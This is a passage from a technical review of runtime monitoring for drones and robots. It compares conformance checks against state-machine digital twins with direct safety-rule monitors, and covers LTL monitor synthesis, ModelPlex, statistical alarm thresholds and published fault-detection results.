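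A set of possible states also doesn't show when one is far more likely than the others. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, by Stoller and colleagues, was an early attempt to account for this, according to *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026). It used a hidden Markov model, which assigns probabilities to moves between unseen states and to the observations each state produces. A monitor can use the model to fill gaps in a trace and compute the probability that the run satisfies a property. In *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) instead assign a risk to each hidden state, such as the probability of an imminent crash, and estimate the risk of the current state. They found that tracking the possible states can take exponentially growing memory when a model contains both probabilities and choices with no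 assigned probabilities, and they offer a more tractable algorithm based on model checking.

### Missing and reordered messages

A lost message can empty the set of states even when the vehicle behaves correctly. Suppose the toy drone flies level, descends and lands, but the "descending" message never arrives. The monitor then receives a level reading followed by an on-the-ground reading, the same pattern as in the crash above, and raises a false alarm.

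Sequence numbers would help by letting the monitor detect a missing message and advance the machine twice before comparing. The machine can go from Cruising through Landing to Grounded in two steps, so the monitor would no longer raise an alarm when the Landing message is lost. But it would also raise no alarm if the drone crashed during the gap.

For a rule such as "always at least 40 metres apart", a missing reading can't cause a false alarm but can hide a violation. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) treats the correctness rule as a formula that may contain unknown values, which engineers can narrow down by adding assumptions. For example, if a monitor expects a reading every second and receives 58 metres, then nothing, then 42 metres, the drones could have been closer than 40 metres at the missing reading.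 But if the engineers can assume that the drones never approach each other faster than 17 m/s, the missing separation was at least 41 metres, which satisfies the rule.

Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. Hallé and colleagues note that when several components produce events almost simultaneously, the recorded order may be arbitrary. For the toy drone on the ground, "take-off command" followed by "land command" ends in Landing, but the reverse order ends in Cruising because a land command has no effect on a grounded drone. Sorting by timestamp fixes this if the components' clocks agree closely enough, though waiting for late messages delays the verdict. If they don't, the monitor can try both orders and keep the states from each.

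### Conformance is not safety

The loop above checks conformance, meaning whether the vehicle did what its twin allows. A property check asks whether the vehicle broke a safety rule. It's easy to confuse the two when the safety rules are part of the twin, as in Iqbal and colleagues' design. One comparison can then cover both, but only to the extent that the twin really contains the rules. There are four possible combinations:

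| | Keeps the 40-metre rule | Breaks the 40-metre rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does what the twin allows | An ordinary flight | The twin has a guard of 25 metres instead of 40, and the drone resumes cruising 30 metres from another drone |
| Does something the twin forbids | The drone breaks off a landing because a dog has run onto the pad | The drone speeds up towards another drone and passes it at 34 metres |

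The drone with the 25-metre guard is the most worrying case for a system built on declared behaviour. It does exactly what its twin describes, so it passes the conformance check, and only an additional separation rule would detect the problem. The problem can also arise without a wrong number in the twin. The four small machines in Iqbal and Buhnova's 2024 design don't cover separation, so a drone could conform to them while passing ten metres from another.

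In the opposite case, the drone sensibly avoids the dog, but the comparison raises an alarm because the toy twin has no transition for that action. If a receiving drone lowers its trust in the sender because of this alarm, the sender loses trust only because the twin is incomplete.

In *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024) separate the two questions by adding a fourth verdict. Their monitor takes a rule and an assumption about how the system behaves, which a twin can supply, and returns "satisfied", "violated", "unknown" or "out-of-model". "Out-of-model" means that no run of the assumed model fits the observations, which is the empty set described earlier. It doesn't mean that the vehicle broke the rule.

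A separate rule monitor is still needed even with the fourth verdict. Once the observations no longer fit the model, the assumption can't support any conclusion about the rule, and that's when an operator would most want one. Even while the observations fit, the assumption can do harm, because it lets the monitor declare a rule satisfied earlier than the observations alone would justify, and that verdict may be wrong if the twin is wrong. It seems safer to run one monitor with the twin and another that checks the rule directly.

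### A worked example

Suppose a drone approaches another drone that is hovering. The safety rule requires them to stay at least 40 metres apart, and the approaching drone's twin does not allow acceleration while they are between 40 and 60 metres apart. These numbers are invented.

| Time | Separation | Drone's behaviour | Conformance check | 40-metre rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 72 m | Braking | No violation | Not yet decided |
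| 1 s | 58 m | Braking | No violation | Not yet decided |
| 2 s | 48 m | Braking | No violation | Not yet decided |
| 3 s | 42 m | Accelerating | Violated | Not yet decided |
| 4 s | 34 m | Accelerating | Already violated | Violated |

The conformance check fires at the fourth reading, one second before the reading that breaks the 40-metre rule. This early warning is the main advantage of checking against a twin, because the twin can exclude the steps that lead to danger as well as the danger itself.

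However, the warning is shorter than it looks. The first four separations fit a drone that brakes steadily at 4 m/s² and is still closing at 4 m/s when it reaches 42 metres. If it had kept braking, it would have stopped at exactly 40 metres. To reach 34 metres a second later, it has to accelerate at 8 m/s², crossing the 40-metre line after about 0.4 seconds. The rule monitor detects the crossing only at the next reading.

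The warning also depends on measuring acceleration directly. The separation falls by 14, 10, 6 and then 8 metres between successive readings. At the fourth reading the falls are still getting smaller, so an observer with only positions would conclude that the drone was braking. The increase from 6 to 8 appears only at the fifth reading, when the drone has already broken the 40-metre rule, so a conformance check using only positions would give no warning. The check also gives no warning if the fourth message is lost.

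Reordering causes a different kind of error. If the readings of 48 and 42 metres swap places, the separation appears to fall by 14 metres and then by 16. A monitor that calculates acceleration from positions would report that the drone sped up inside the forbidden band, when it was braking.

### From a rule to a monitor

Checking the 40-metre rule requires only a comparison with a number. Rules about the order of events are easier to get wrong. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) gives a procedure for automatically generating monitors from such rules, written as formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL).

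Their three verdicts depend on how the trace could continue. A rule is violated if no continuation could satisfy it, and satisfied if every continuation would. Otherwise, it is not yet decided. Their example comes from ordinary software, where a program must not start new threads before it has finished initialising. A drone equivalent is "no take-off until the self-test has passed", or

¬takeoff U passed

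where U means "until". The procedure has six steps:

1. Take the formula and its negation.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton, which is a state machine that reads endless traces and accepts those that visit certain states infinitely often.
3. For every state, work out whether the automaton could still accept some endless trace from there.
4. Mark the states where it could. This gives two machines that read finite traces.
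5. Make both machines deterministic.
6. Combine them into one machine and merge any states that behave alike.

Both machines advance as the trace arrives. If the rule's machine leaves its marked states, no continuation of the trace can satisfy the rule, and the verdict is "violated". If the negation's machine leaves its marked states, no continuation can break the rule, and the verdict is "satisfied". While both remain in marked states, the outcome is undecided.

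The finished monitor for the self-test rule has three states. It starts as "undecided", moves to "satisfied" if the drone passes its self-test first, and moves to "violated" if the drone takes off first. It never leaves either of the last two states, so monitoring can stop once it reaches one. If both events happen in the same step, the formula counts as satisfied, which the engineer may not have intended.

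The monitor gives a verdict as soon as the trace settles whether the rule is satisfied or violated. Some rules can never be settled this way, such as "The drone returns to base again and again, forever", because any finite trace could continue in a way that satisfies the rule or in a way that violates it. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors from 97 usable LTL formulas in a public collection of specifications, and 43 of the monitors had a single state and could only output "not yet decided". Generating the monitor before the flight is one way for an engineer to find such rules.

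In their implementation, Bauer and colleagues avoid the fifth step by keeping the nondeterministic machines and tracking the set of states each could be in, as the observer of the toy drone did.

Many useful rules can be checked more simply. Estivill-Castro and Hexel (2017), in *Deterministic Executable Models Verified Efficiently at Runtime*, build monitors that are themselves state machines, mostly from lists of forbidden combinations of states. For example, the north–south and east–west machines for a set of traffic lights must not both be in their green states. The monitor checks this condition at regular intervals. Most of the safety conditions they found in case studies had this simple form. The rule missing from the 2024 drone design could also take this form, with an engineer adding one line to forbid the turning machine from being in U-turn while the acceleration machine is in emergency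 braking.

Other rules concern sequences. The lights must go from green to amber to red, for example, and the monitor has to detect any trace that departs from this cycle. Estivill-Castro and Hexel suggest writing the permitted cycle as a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns in sequences, and generating the monitor from it. The generated machines can be too large for a person to read, but the expressions stay short. They also tried their approach on a simulated ground robot that could tip over if it accelerated with its arm extended. The monitor reads the arm's position, calculates the centre of gravity and adjusts the maximum permitted acceleration, so even checking for a forbidden combination may require a physical calculation.

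### Adding deadlines

LTL measures time in steps rather than seconds. If X means "at the next step", the formula XXX brake requires braking at the third step from now, whether the steps are a tenth of a second or a minute apart. For rules about real time, Bauer and colleagues use TLTL, a timed version of LTL that gives each event two clocks. The first records how long ago the event last occurred. The second gives the time until it next occurs, which a monitor can't read. The monitor instead stores a constraint, such as "braking must begin between 0 and 2 seconds from now", and tightens it as time passes. The rule is violated once no future event can meet the constraint.

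The braking deadline from the previous section (below 0.5 m/s within 2.5 seconds of entering S4) needs only one ordinary clock. A monitor for it could have three states, Idle, Waiting and Violated, and a clock c:

- Idle to Waiting, on "enter S4", with c set to zero
- Waiting to Idle, on "speed below 0.5 m/s", if c ≤ 2.5 s
- Waiting to Violated, as soon as c > 2.5 s

The last transition has no event. If the monitor acts only when a message arrives, a drone that enters S4 and then stops sending messages will never trigger this transition, so the monitor needs its own timer.

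A state machine with clocks is a timed automaton. Its full state consists of the current location (such as Waiting) and the value of every clock. Since clocks take continuous values, there are infinitely many states, so Cimatti and colleagues group them into zones, ranges of clock values that the algorithm can handle together. The times of their observations can also be imprecise. If the drone slowed down at some point between 2.4 and 2.7 seconds after entering S4, some of the possible traces meet the deadline and others miss it, so neither "satisfied" nor "violated" would be justified.

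Assumptions can sometimes let a monitor reach a verdict despite hidden events and imprecise times. In one of Cimatti and colleagues' examples, a rule requires an event a within the first 10 time units and no event b within the first 20. Here a could stand for a successful self-test and b for an internal fault that the monitor can't observe. Without further information, the monitor could never confirm the rule. The example therefore assumes that no fault occurs in the first time unit or within 10 units after a self-test. The monitor observes self-tests at time 0, at some time between 6 and 7, and at some time between 15 and 16. Each one rules out a fault for the next 10 units, and together they leave no gap before time 20. The monitor can therefore report at time 16 that the rule is satisfied, though this could be wrong if the assumption about self-tests doesn't hold.

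### ModelPlex: checking the motion itself

The discrete twin in the worked example does not model physics, and it forbids acceleration between 40 and 60 metres at any speed. A drone that is 62 metres away and closing at 20 m/s may still accelerate, although braking at 4 m/s² it would need 50 metres to stop and has only 22 before it reaches the 40-metre mark. It would conform to its twin until it could no longer avoid breaking the rule.

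The main alternative is to start from a model of continuous motion. Engineers can model a vehicle's controller and its physics as a hybrid system, which combines discrete decisions with differential equations, and prove that the model never enters an unsafe state. But the proof covers only the model, as the *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) addresses this by deriving from the proved model the conditions each observed step must meet for the proof to apply.

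They explain the method with a water tank. The level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. A controller sets the flow f, which can be anything from −1 (draining) to 1 litre per second, and it runs again after at most ε seconds. To rule out an overflow before the next decision, the model limits the flow to (m − x)/ε. The monitor compares each sampled state with the one before. With a plus sign for new values, and t⁺ for the time since the last decision, the conditions are:

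- −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε
- x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺
- x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0
- 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

The first condition checks the controller's decision, the second checks the physics, and the others check that the level isn't negative and that the controller ran on time.

The first condition detects an excessive inflow as soon as the controller chooses it, whereas a check that the level is below the maximum would fail only after the tank had overflowed. For example, if a 100-litre tank contains 99.5 litres and its controller runs every second, the largest permitted inflow is 0.5 litres per second. If the controller chooses 0.8, the level is still legal at that moment, but it will reach 100.3 litres before the next decision.

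Mitsch and Platzer derive three monitors from a model. The controller monitor checks a command before it reaches the valve or motor, and a safe default can replace a bad command. The model monitor checks afterwards whether the physical result matches the equations. For example, if a tank was supposed to gain 0.2 litres but lost 0.3, it may be leaking. The prediction monitor checks whether the command would remain safe until the next decision under the worst disturbance the engineers have allowed for. It is needed because the model monitor may detect a deviation only after the system has become unsafe.

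The derivation begins with a logical statement that some run of the model leads from the old state to the new one. This is the right condition to check, but it contains loops, free choices and differential equations, so evaluating it during operation would be very hard. A theorem prover therefore simplifies it beforehand by removing whatever it can prove true for all values, and the remaining arithmetic becomes the monitor. This also avoids some easy mistakes, such as when an engineer reading the conditions off the model by hand sees that the clock starts at zero and requires t⁺ = 0, even though the clock has been running since then.

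A similar controller condition for the drone, worked out by hand and not with ModelPlex, might look like this. Let d be the separation, v the closing speed, a the acceleration the drone chooses for the next ε seconds, and b its maximum braking. If the other drone hovers and the approach is in a straight line, the choice is safe if

d − 40 ≥ vε + aε²/2 + (v + aε)²/2b

provided that the drone is still moving forward, or has just stopped, at the end of the interval. The first two terms on the right give the distance it covers before its next decision, and the last gives the distance it then needs to brake. In the worked example, the drone starts at 72 metres with a closing speed of 16 m/s. With b = 4 m/s² and ε = 1 s, holding its speed would require 48 metres, and it has 32. Braking at 4 m/s² requires exactly 32. So it had to brake as hard as it could from the very first reading, at a distance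 where its twin would have allowed it to accelerate. The twin in the example was unsafe all along.

ModelPlex comes with a correctness theorem that a hand-built discrete twin lacks. If the system starts in a state covered by the proof, and every consecutive pair of samples meets the model monitor's conditions, then every sampled state is safe. The theorem therefore rules out the danger of a vehicle conforming to an unsafe twin, but only for the property that the engineers proved.

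This method requires someone to write the equations and prove them safe, which is far more work than drawing a diagram with 23 boxes. Real measurements will also almost never satisfy the exact equality x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, so a usable monitor needs a model that includes sensor error and disturbances. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose true state the sensors reveal only in part. The monitor also doesn't directly observe the motion between samples. Mitsch and Platzer can cover those intervals only by assuming a limit on how far the real motion can depart from the model. Without such a limit, the monitor still detects deviations at the sampling points, but it can't guarantee that a fallback will start in time.

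## Which violations can the check detect, and which does it miss?

A monitor can detect a violation only if it leaves a sign in the trace. Some violations show in a single reading, while others take a hundred encounters to establish. Published work on drone twins doesn't report measured detection rates, so the evidence here comes from related studies in which engineers checked robots and autopilots against safety rules, mostly in simulation or with replayed messages.

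### Five forms of violation

| Form | Drone | Road vehicle | When it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden transition | Goes from Landing back to Cruising | Goes from waiting at a red light to crossing while the light is still red | At the change of state |
| Required action missing or late | Is still below 600 feet 40 seconds after a take-off command | Is still moving two seconds after emergency braking begins | When the deadline passes |
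| Limit crossed | Comes within 40 metres of another drone, or leaves its permitted area | Drives at 58 km/h where the limit is 50 | At the first reading beyond the limit |
| Illegal command or mode change | Opens its parachute while climbing | Selects reverse at 60 km/h | When the vehicle issues or accepts the command |
| Declared success rate not met | Declares 97% and achieves 90% | Declares that it signals 98% of turns and signals 80% | After many instances |

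Schirmer, Torens and colleagues use the climb deadline, a rule for an experimental NASA aircraft, as an example in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*. The two-second stop comes from *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (2021), by Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues.

Forbidden transitions are the easiest violations to check for, provided that the vehicle reports its state correctly. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, had a fault where it occasionally responded to a pause command by switching to Hold mode but continuing to fly towards the next waypoint. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, describe this as a race condition, where the result depends on which of two parts of the program updates a shared value first. A monitor that reads only the reported mode would record a legal change from Mission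 to Hold. To detect the fault, it also has to check that a drone in Hold stops moving.

A monitor can detect a missing action only if its rules specify what should have happened. *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025), for example, applied a fuzzer, a program that generates many varied inputs, to a simplified model of a drone's controller. The fuzzer found 80 distinct violations of a safety rule, including cases where the parachute stayed packed although the battery was critically low. After a patch, it found none.

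A simple limit check can miss violations. Zizyte's team found that ArduPilot could exceed its speed limit while its speed along each axis stayed below it. With a limit of 10 m/s, a drone flying at 8 m/s north and 8 m/s east passes a separate check on each axis, but its actual speed is 11.3 m/s. In several systems, a commanded speed that was negative or "not a number" also led to a violation. A check that raises an alarm only when the speed is greater than the limit accepts −20 m/s, and it accepts "not a number" because any such comparison with that value is false.

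A monitor can report the margin by which a rule holds, as well as whether it holds. Schirmer and colleagues describe how Toyota has investigated this for testing cars in simulation. If the margin on a safe-distance rule shrinks as engineers raise the cruise speed between runs, they can keep raising it until the rule fails and so find the dangerous setting before anyone drives the car.

Command rules are the same kind of guards that a drone twin already contains. *SAFLITE* (2024) lists four conditions for opening a drone's parachute: the motors are armed, the drone isn't in either of two acrobatic flight modes, it isn't climbing, and it is above a minimum altitude. An onboard monitor can check all four, but a second drone nearby can observe only whether the drone is climbing and how high it is.

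### Testing a declared success rate

The parcel drone in Iqbal and Buhnova's 2024 design declares that it will keep its indicated speed relative to its neighbours in 97 of the next 100 instances. The design doesn't specify how many failures should trigger an alarm. Read literally, the declaration allows three failures, so a fourth violates it. But if 97% is the drone's average success rate, a drone that performs as declared will have four or more failures in about 35% of blocks of 100 instances by chance.

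It makes more sense to treat the declaration as a statistical claim and choose a threshold. Let p be the true probability of failure in each instance, and assume that the instances are independent. The probability of exactly k failures in 100 is

P(k) = C(100, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k instances out of 100. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at seven or more failures. For an honest drone, p = 0.03, and the probabilities of zero to six failures are 4.8%, 14.7%, 22.5%, 22.7%, 17.1%, 10.1% and 5.0%. They add up to 96.9%, so the monitor wrongly flags the drone 3.1% of the time.

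For a drone whose true success rate is 90%, p = 0.1. The probabilities of zero to six failures now add up to only 11.7%, so the monitor catches it 88.3% of the time. The other thresholds show what engineers give up in each direction:

| Alarm at | Honest drone (97%) flagged | 94% drone caught | 90% drone caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 failures | 35% | 86% | 99% |
| 6 failures | 8% | 56% | 94% |
| 7 failures | 3% | 39% | 88% |
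| 8 failures | 1% | 25% | 79% |

The drone that succeeds 94% of the time fails at twice its declared rate, but an alarm threshold of seven failures misses it more than half the time. With 500 instances and a threshold of 23 failures, the monitor would catch it about 93% of the time, and would still raise a false alarm only about 3% of the time for a drone that meets its declared rate.

Collecting 500 instances is difficult because two delivery drones that pass each other may produce only one or two. Many observers would have to pool their records and agree on what counts as one instance. The monitor can raise the alarm before the end of the block, as soon as it has counted seven failures. A drone that succeeds in 90% of instances reaches its seventh failure after 70 instances on average.

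At a false alarm rate of 3% per block, an honest drone has a better than even chance of at least one false alarm within 22 blocks. The parcel drone declares five such rates, and if each had its own independent test with a 3% false alarm rate, about one block in seven would produce a false alarm. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful because gusty wind can cause several in a row. On a windy afternoon, an honest drone could exceed the threshold much more often than the formula predicts. Isolating a drone because of one such alarm would be harsh.

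### Commands in the wrong order

Many ground stations communicate with drones through MAVLink, a messaging protocol that PX4 and ArduPilot use. MAVLink defines the format of each message but doesn't enforce a sensible order for them.

Uploading a flight plan shows why order matters. The ground station first sends the number of waypoints in the plan. The drone then requests them one by one, and the upload succeeds only when all of them have arrived. ArduPilot once had a fault in how it managed memory left over from earlier flights, so a drone could accept fewer waypoints than the stated number and fly a route that mixed old and new ones. A monitor of speed and attitude would have missed this fault, because both would have been normal on the wrong route.

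*From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (Amorim, Gazzillo and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker called Platum for this kind of fault. For each step of the exchange, an engineer specifies the sender, the receiver, the message type, its contents and a condition on those contents. Platum confirms that the specification has no ambiguous branches, dead ends, transitions to missing states, or loops that could run without any message. It then generates a finite-state machine in C. The machine sits between the ground station and the drone and forwards only messages that match the specification, so it can block a bad command before the drone acts on it.

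For an upload of three waypoints, the machine stores the number 3 and starts a counter at zero. Each request must match the counter, and each delivered waypoint increases it by one. The drone may report success only when the counter reaches 3, so reporting success after two waypoints violates the protocol. The stored number and the counter both have an upper limit, so the machine remains finite. The twin's guards would also need to compare messages with stored numbers.

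Platum builds on an earlier checker, DATUM, which could enforce the same kind of rule but needed more memory and required engineers to write parts of a mathematical proof alongside the protocol. Amorim and colleagues tested Platum with a simulated ArduPilot drone, measuring speed and memory use but not how many faults it catches. Platum so far covers only the upload of flight plans. They leave for future work a formal proof that the generated monitor is correct.

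A check on message order can't detect when an autopilot mishandles a valid message. Liang and colleagues found handlers in PX4 and ArduPilot that accept a command's parameter and then silently drop it. The message exchange still looks correct, so only the drone's later behaviour can reveal the error.

### Faults that only a safety rule reveals

Testers often judge software by whether it crashes, which is easy to detect automatically. But a robot can break a safety rule without its software crashing, so testers also need invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. Zizyte and colleagues set out to show how many faults testers would miss by checking only for software crashes.

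The researchers recorded the internal messages of working robots during demonstrations and tests, replayed them with altered values, and checked the logs against invariants. They were looking for faults during development, so the results don't measure how a live monitor would perform in traffic. The clearest result comes from System A, an uncrewed ground vehicle and the only proprietary system in the study with a written safety specification. Of its 27 bugs, 22 were found only by checking invariants. Half of those 22 required a complex invariant, one that depends on earlier states or on time.

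The share was much lower for four open-source systems:

| System | Bugs found | Found only through invariants |
|---|---|---|
| System A (ground vehicle) | 27 | 22 |
| ArduPilot (drone) | 16 | 2 |
| Fetch (warehouse robot) | 12 | 4 |
| TurtleBot3 (small rover) | 5 | 2 |
| Niryo One (robot arm) | 1 | 1 |

Part of this gap may be due to the specification, because testers can find violations only of rules they know about. But the two groups aren't directly comparable, because the researchers counted each diagnosed report to the developers as one bug for System A, while for the open-source systems they estimated the number of bugs from distinct combinations of scenario and altered input. The paper also covers only the systems that the team had tested with invariants, out of more than 25 it had tested in ten years. The other four proprietary systems add little evidence, because the paper's text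 and table give different counts for them.

Without a specification, testers can still estimate timing limits from a robot's normal behavior. If it normally sends a message at least every 0.1 seconds, for example, they can flag any gap longer than 0.3 seconds. The researchers used limits like this to find potential infinite loops in System A. A twin could include such a rule for its own telemetry.

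*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of robot testing, describes newer fuzzers that look for broken invariants and violated physical constraints as well as crashes. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues come closest to testing a state-machine twin in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026). They studied how two state machines interact in a search-and-rescue drone. One covers the mission, with states such as take-off and hovering, and the other covers the PX4 autopilot's flight modes.

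Of 11,160 simulated flights with commands injected at different moments, 77 ended in failure. Analysis of the failures produced 11 cases. Eight were real faults, such as a drone that ignored a command to land while hovering. The drone's developers had found only one of the eight in 18 months of ordinary work, which included thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. The other three were false alarms, because PX4 treats two of its hover modes as the same on a multirotor drone and the checker's rules didn't account for this.

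One of the real faults shows how much the choice of states matters. During take-off, a pilot's attempt to take manual control sometimes failed. It failed in every run when the pilot acted within the first second, in 65% of runs when the pilot acted between one and five seconds, and in none after that. Take-off begins in one autopilot mode and continues in another, and manual control worked only in the second. In a twin with a single Take-off state, the same transition would seem to work at random.

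Liang and colleagues looked for flaws in the autopilots themselves. They used language models to search the code of PX4 and ArduPilot and found 428 suspected flaws, of which 193 could be tested in simulation. After simulated flights and a review by two experts, 105 previously unknown flaws remained, none of which leads directly to a software crash. The 105 consist of 57 cases of mishandled command inputs, 29 of inconsistent internal states, 11 departures from the MAVLink specification and eight safeguards that failed to apply.

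The team also compared three ways of finding such flaws in flight logs, using 25 logs with a flaw and 25 without.

| Method | Flaws found (of 25) | False alarms (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that knows which flaw to look for | 19 | 3 |
| Language model without that knowledge | 18 | 11 |
| Detector trained on speed and acceleration | 4 | 15 |

The flawed logs came from faults that the team's own tool had already found, which favours the language model, but the comparison still suggests that abnormal motion is a poor sign of this kind of fault. Knowing what to look for hardly changed the number of flaws found, but it cut false alarms from 11 to 3. This lends some support to checking against a twin, which also gives the monitor specific behaviour to check for.

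### From one sensor to the whole operation

Most of these examples concern the drone as a whole, but a monitor can also check its parts. Schirmer and colleagues sort rules for aircraft into five levels, taking the lower three from existing aviation standards and adding the upper two for autonomous flight. The examples below are from Schirmer's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, which develops the same scheme.

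| Level | What a monitor checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One component | The laser scanner delivers a valid measurement at least once a second |
| System | Related components | Acceleration added up over a second matches the change in velocity |
| Aircraft | Several systems together | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within a second |
| Mission | The current task | The drone reaches waypoint A, then B, then G |
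| Operation | Limits on every mission | The drone triggers a safe landing within 30 seconds when an emergency helicopter enters the airspace |

A finite-state machine suits the waypoint rule well because the rule is about order. With a clock, it can also handle the altimeter and helicopter rules. It is less suitable for rules about averages, such as one that allows the mean altitude to change by at most five metres from one second to the next, and it is awkward for spatial rules. For example, checking that there is always an emergency landing site within one kilometre requires a map of landing sites, which a list of flight states doesn't contain.

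Some rules apply to objects that appear during the flight. For example, a drone that must stay 40 metres from every other drone needs a separate check for each one it meets, and nobody knows beforehand how many there will be. Schirmer points out that an unlimited number of checks would need unlimited memory. So engineers would have to set a maximum, and the monitor would miss a violation involving any drone beyond it.

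An onboard monitor can in principle cover all five levels. A second drone can check only separation, and the route if it knows the waypoints. Iqbal and Buhnova's design therefore leaves most of the lower levels to each drone's own monitor.

### What the check misses

The check misses some faults in which a vehicle keeps taking permitted actions but never makes progress. In PX4, a waypoint's altitude can be relative to the drone's home position. Liang and colleagues found that if an operator changes the home altitude during a flight, the autopilot keeps flying to the old target altitude but checks for arrival at the new one. The drone may then circle the waypoint indefinitely because the autopilot never registers its arrival. The monitor never reports a violation, because every state in the trace is legal and "the drone eventually reaches the next waypoint" is a liveness property.

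Some monitors give a provisional verdict of "presumably false" while such a requirement is outstanding, but a deadline is more useful. In a test flight with ten waypoints, Schirmer's monitor required the drone to come within five metres of each waypoint, with a limit of 30 seconds. The drone stayed within ten metres of its planned path for the whole mission, so a check of its position alone would have found nothing wrong. The timer showed that it reached one waypoint late and never came close enough to the last one. Someone still has to choose the deadline, and 30 seconds may be generous on a calm day but too short in a headwind.

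**Events between readings.** A violation can begin and end between two readings, as with the two drones that pass each other on parallel tracks 39 metres apart. Schirmer's geofence monitor, which enforces a virtual boundary, therefore draws a straight line between successive positions and checks whether it crosses the boundary. This catches a drone that flies across a narrow no-fly strip between readings, but misses one that goes five metres over a straight boundary and returns before the next reading, because the line between the readings stays inside.

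The check misses hazards that no state describes. The toy drone twin has no variable for the parcel, so a parcel that comes loose changes nothing in the trace. Adding the command "release parcel" would help only partly. Liang's team had to set aside 235 of its 428 suspected flaws because they depended on hardware such as cameras, winches and grippers, and the simulator could show that the autopilot accepted a command but not its physical effect. A monitor for a real drone has the same problem if it reads the command but has no sensor on the gripper.

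Often nobody has written the rule down. Zizyte and colleagues found no testable safety specification in the design documents of most systems they tested. They also found and reported that one assistive robot's arm could hit the robot's own body. The fault went unfixed, and the collision later happened during use, damaging the tool at the end of the arm beyond repair.

**The check misses unsafe behaviour that the twin allows.** A twin may contain the four conditions for opening a parachute but no rule for when the drone must open it. A drone that falls with its parachute packed would then conform to its twin.

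Rules can also go out of date during a flight. PX4 checks a flight plan against the geofence before the mission starts. If an operator adds a no-fly zone afterwards, PX4 doesn't reliably check the plan again, and the drone may fly into the new zone. A monitor would detect this only if it had the updated boundary. A monitor that copies its limits from the autopilot can also miss violations, because it copies any invalid limits too. For example, some command handlers accepted invalid values for a geofence's radius, and a monitor that used the same radius would check against a useless boundary.

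### When the monitor shares the vehicle's mistake

The rule d ≥ 40 is about the true distance, but the monitor only has an estimate. If the drone's camera system estimates that another drone is 48 metres away when it is really 33 metres away, the autopilot won't brake for it. A monitor that reads the same estimate will miss the violation, even though the logic of its check is correct. A self-driving car that fails to recognise a pedestrian has the same problem if its monitor relies on the car's own list of detected objects.

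The usual solution is to give the monitor a different source of data. Schirmer tested this on a six-rotor drone that flew over mannequins while a neural network searched its camera images for people. Whenever the network reported a person, the monitor checked whether a laser scanner had also detected an object in the corresponding place. The drone's ground station showed the detection as confirmed if the scanner had, and as false if it hadn't. In flight, the monitor confirmed correct detections and rejected a false one, but the thesis gives these as examples and doesn't report an error rate.

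The monitor checks only the people the network has found, so it can reject a detection of someone who isn't there but can't catch a person the network has missed. For collision avoidance, missing a person is the more dangerous error. Engineers could reverse the check and require a matching network detection for every object the laser scanner finds, but then each bush and lamp post could raise an alarm.

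Consistency checks don't need a second view of the scene. The system-level rule in Schirmer's table compares acceleration with the change in velocity, and a sudden fault in either sensor would make the two disagree. But a constant error can go undetected. If a drone's satellite receiver places it 15 metres too far east throughout the flight, its calculated velocity and acceleration are still correct, and only an independent position measurement would reveal the offset. When two sources disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong.

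Separate sensors also aren't fully independent in practice. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss 5% of obstacles and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same obstacle 0.25% of the time. But if fog hides 2% of obstacles from both, they will both miss at least that 2%, which is eight times as many.

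## What have tests on real and simulated vehicles shown?

Iqbal and colleagues never ran their 23-state drone twin or flew a drone, even in simulation, so they had no data for counting detections or false alarms. Their paper's evaluation section only describes a delivery scenario in which drones carry geophysical sensors to places without roads, and a drone and a ground robot bring medicine or test samples to a hospital. The team left evaluation by runtime compliance checks to future work, and a year later Iqbal and Buhnova still listed a realistic simulation among their plans.

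The same group tested a different kind of twin in *Trial by Twin* (Iqbal, Bangui and Rossi, 2025), which subjected a simulated drone delivery system to several attacks on trust between drones. *Trust Management between Systems*, a summary from their laboratory, Lasaris, describes a twin built from measurements in the AirSim simulator, such as the health of a drone's sensors and how central the drone is in the swarm's network. Machine-learning models estimate how well the swarm coordinates and label each drone "trusted" or "malicious". The summary names the models that did best but gives no error rates. The label doesn't identify a forbidden transition, so the test provides little evidence about how well comparing a drone with a state machine works.

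The other tests come from related systems: a small wheeled robot, a simulated car and some NASA drones, all with monitors that check rules.

### A cloud twin for a small robot

The robot that Betzer and colleagues used is a TurtleBot3 Burger, a two-wheeled machine with a small onboard computer and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to its surroundings at 360 angles. It exchanges data with its twin through MQTT, a protocol in which programs publish messages on named topics and other programs subscribe to them. The team specified three properties for TeSSLa to turn into monitors:

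- The braking distance is no longer than the distance to the nearest obstacle within 30 degrees of the robot's heading.
- The expected speed, at which the wheels turn, exceeds the actual speed over the ground by no more than a tolerance δ.
- No lidar reading exceeds either of its neighbours by more than a tolerance γ.

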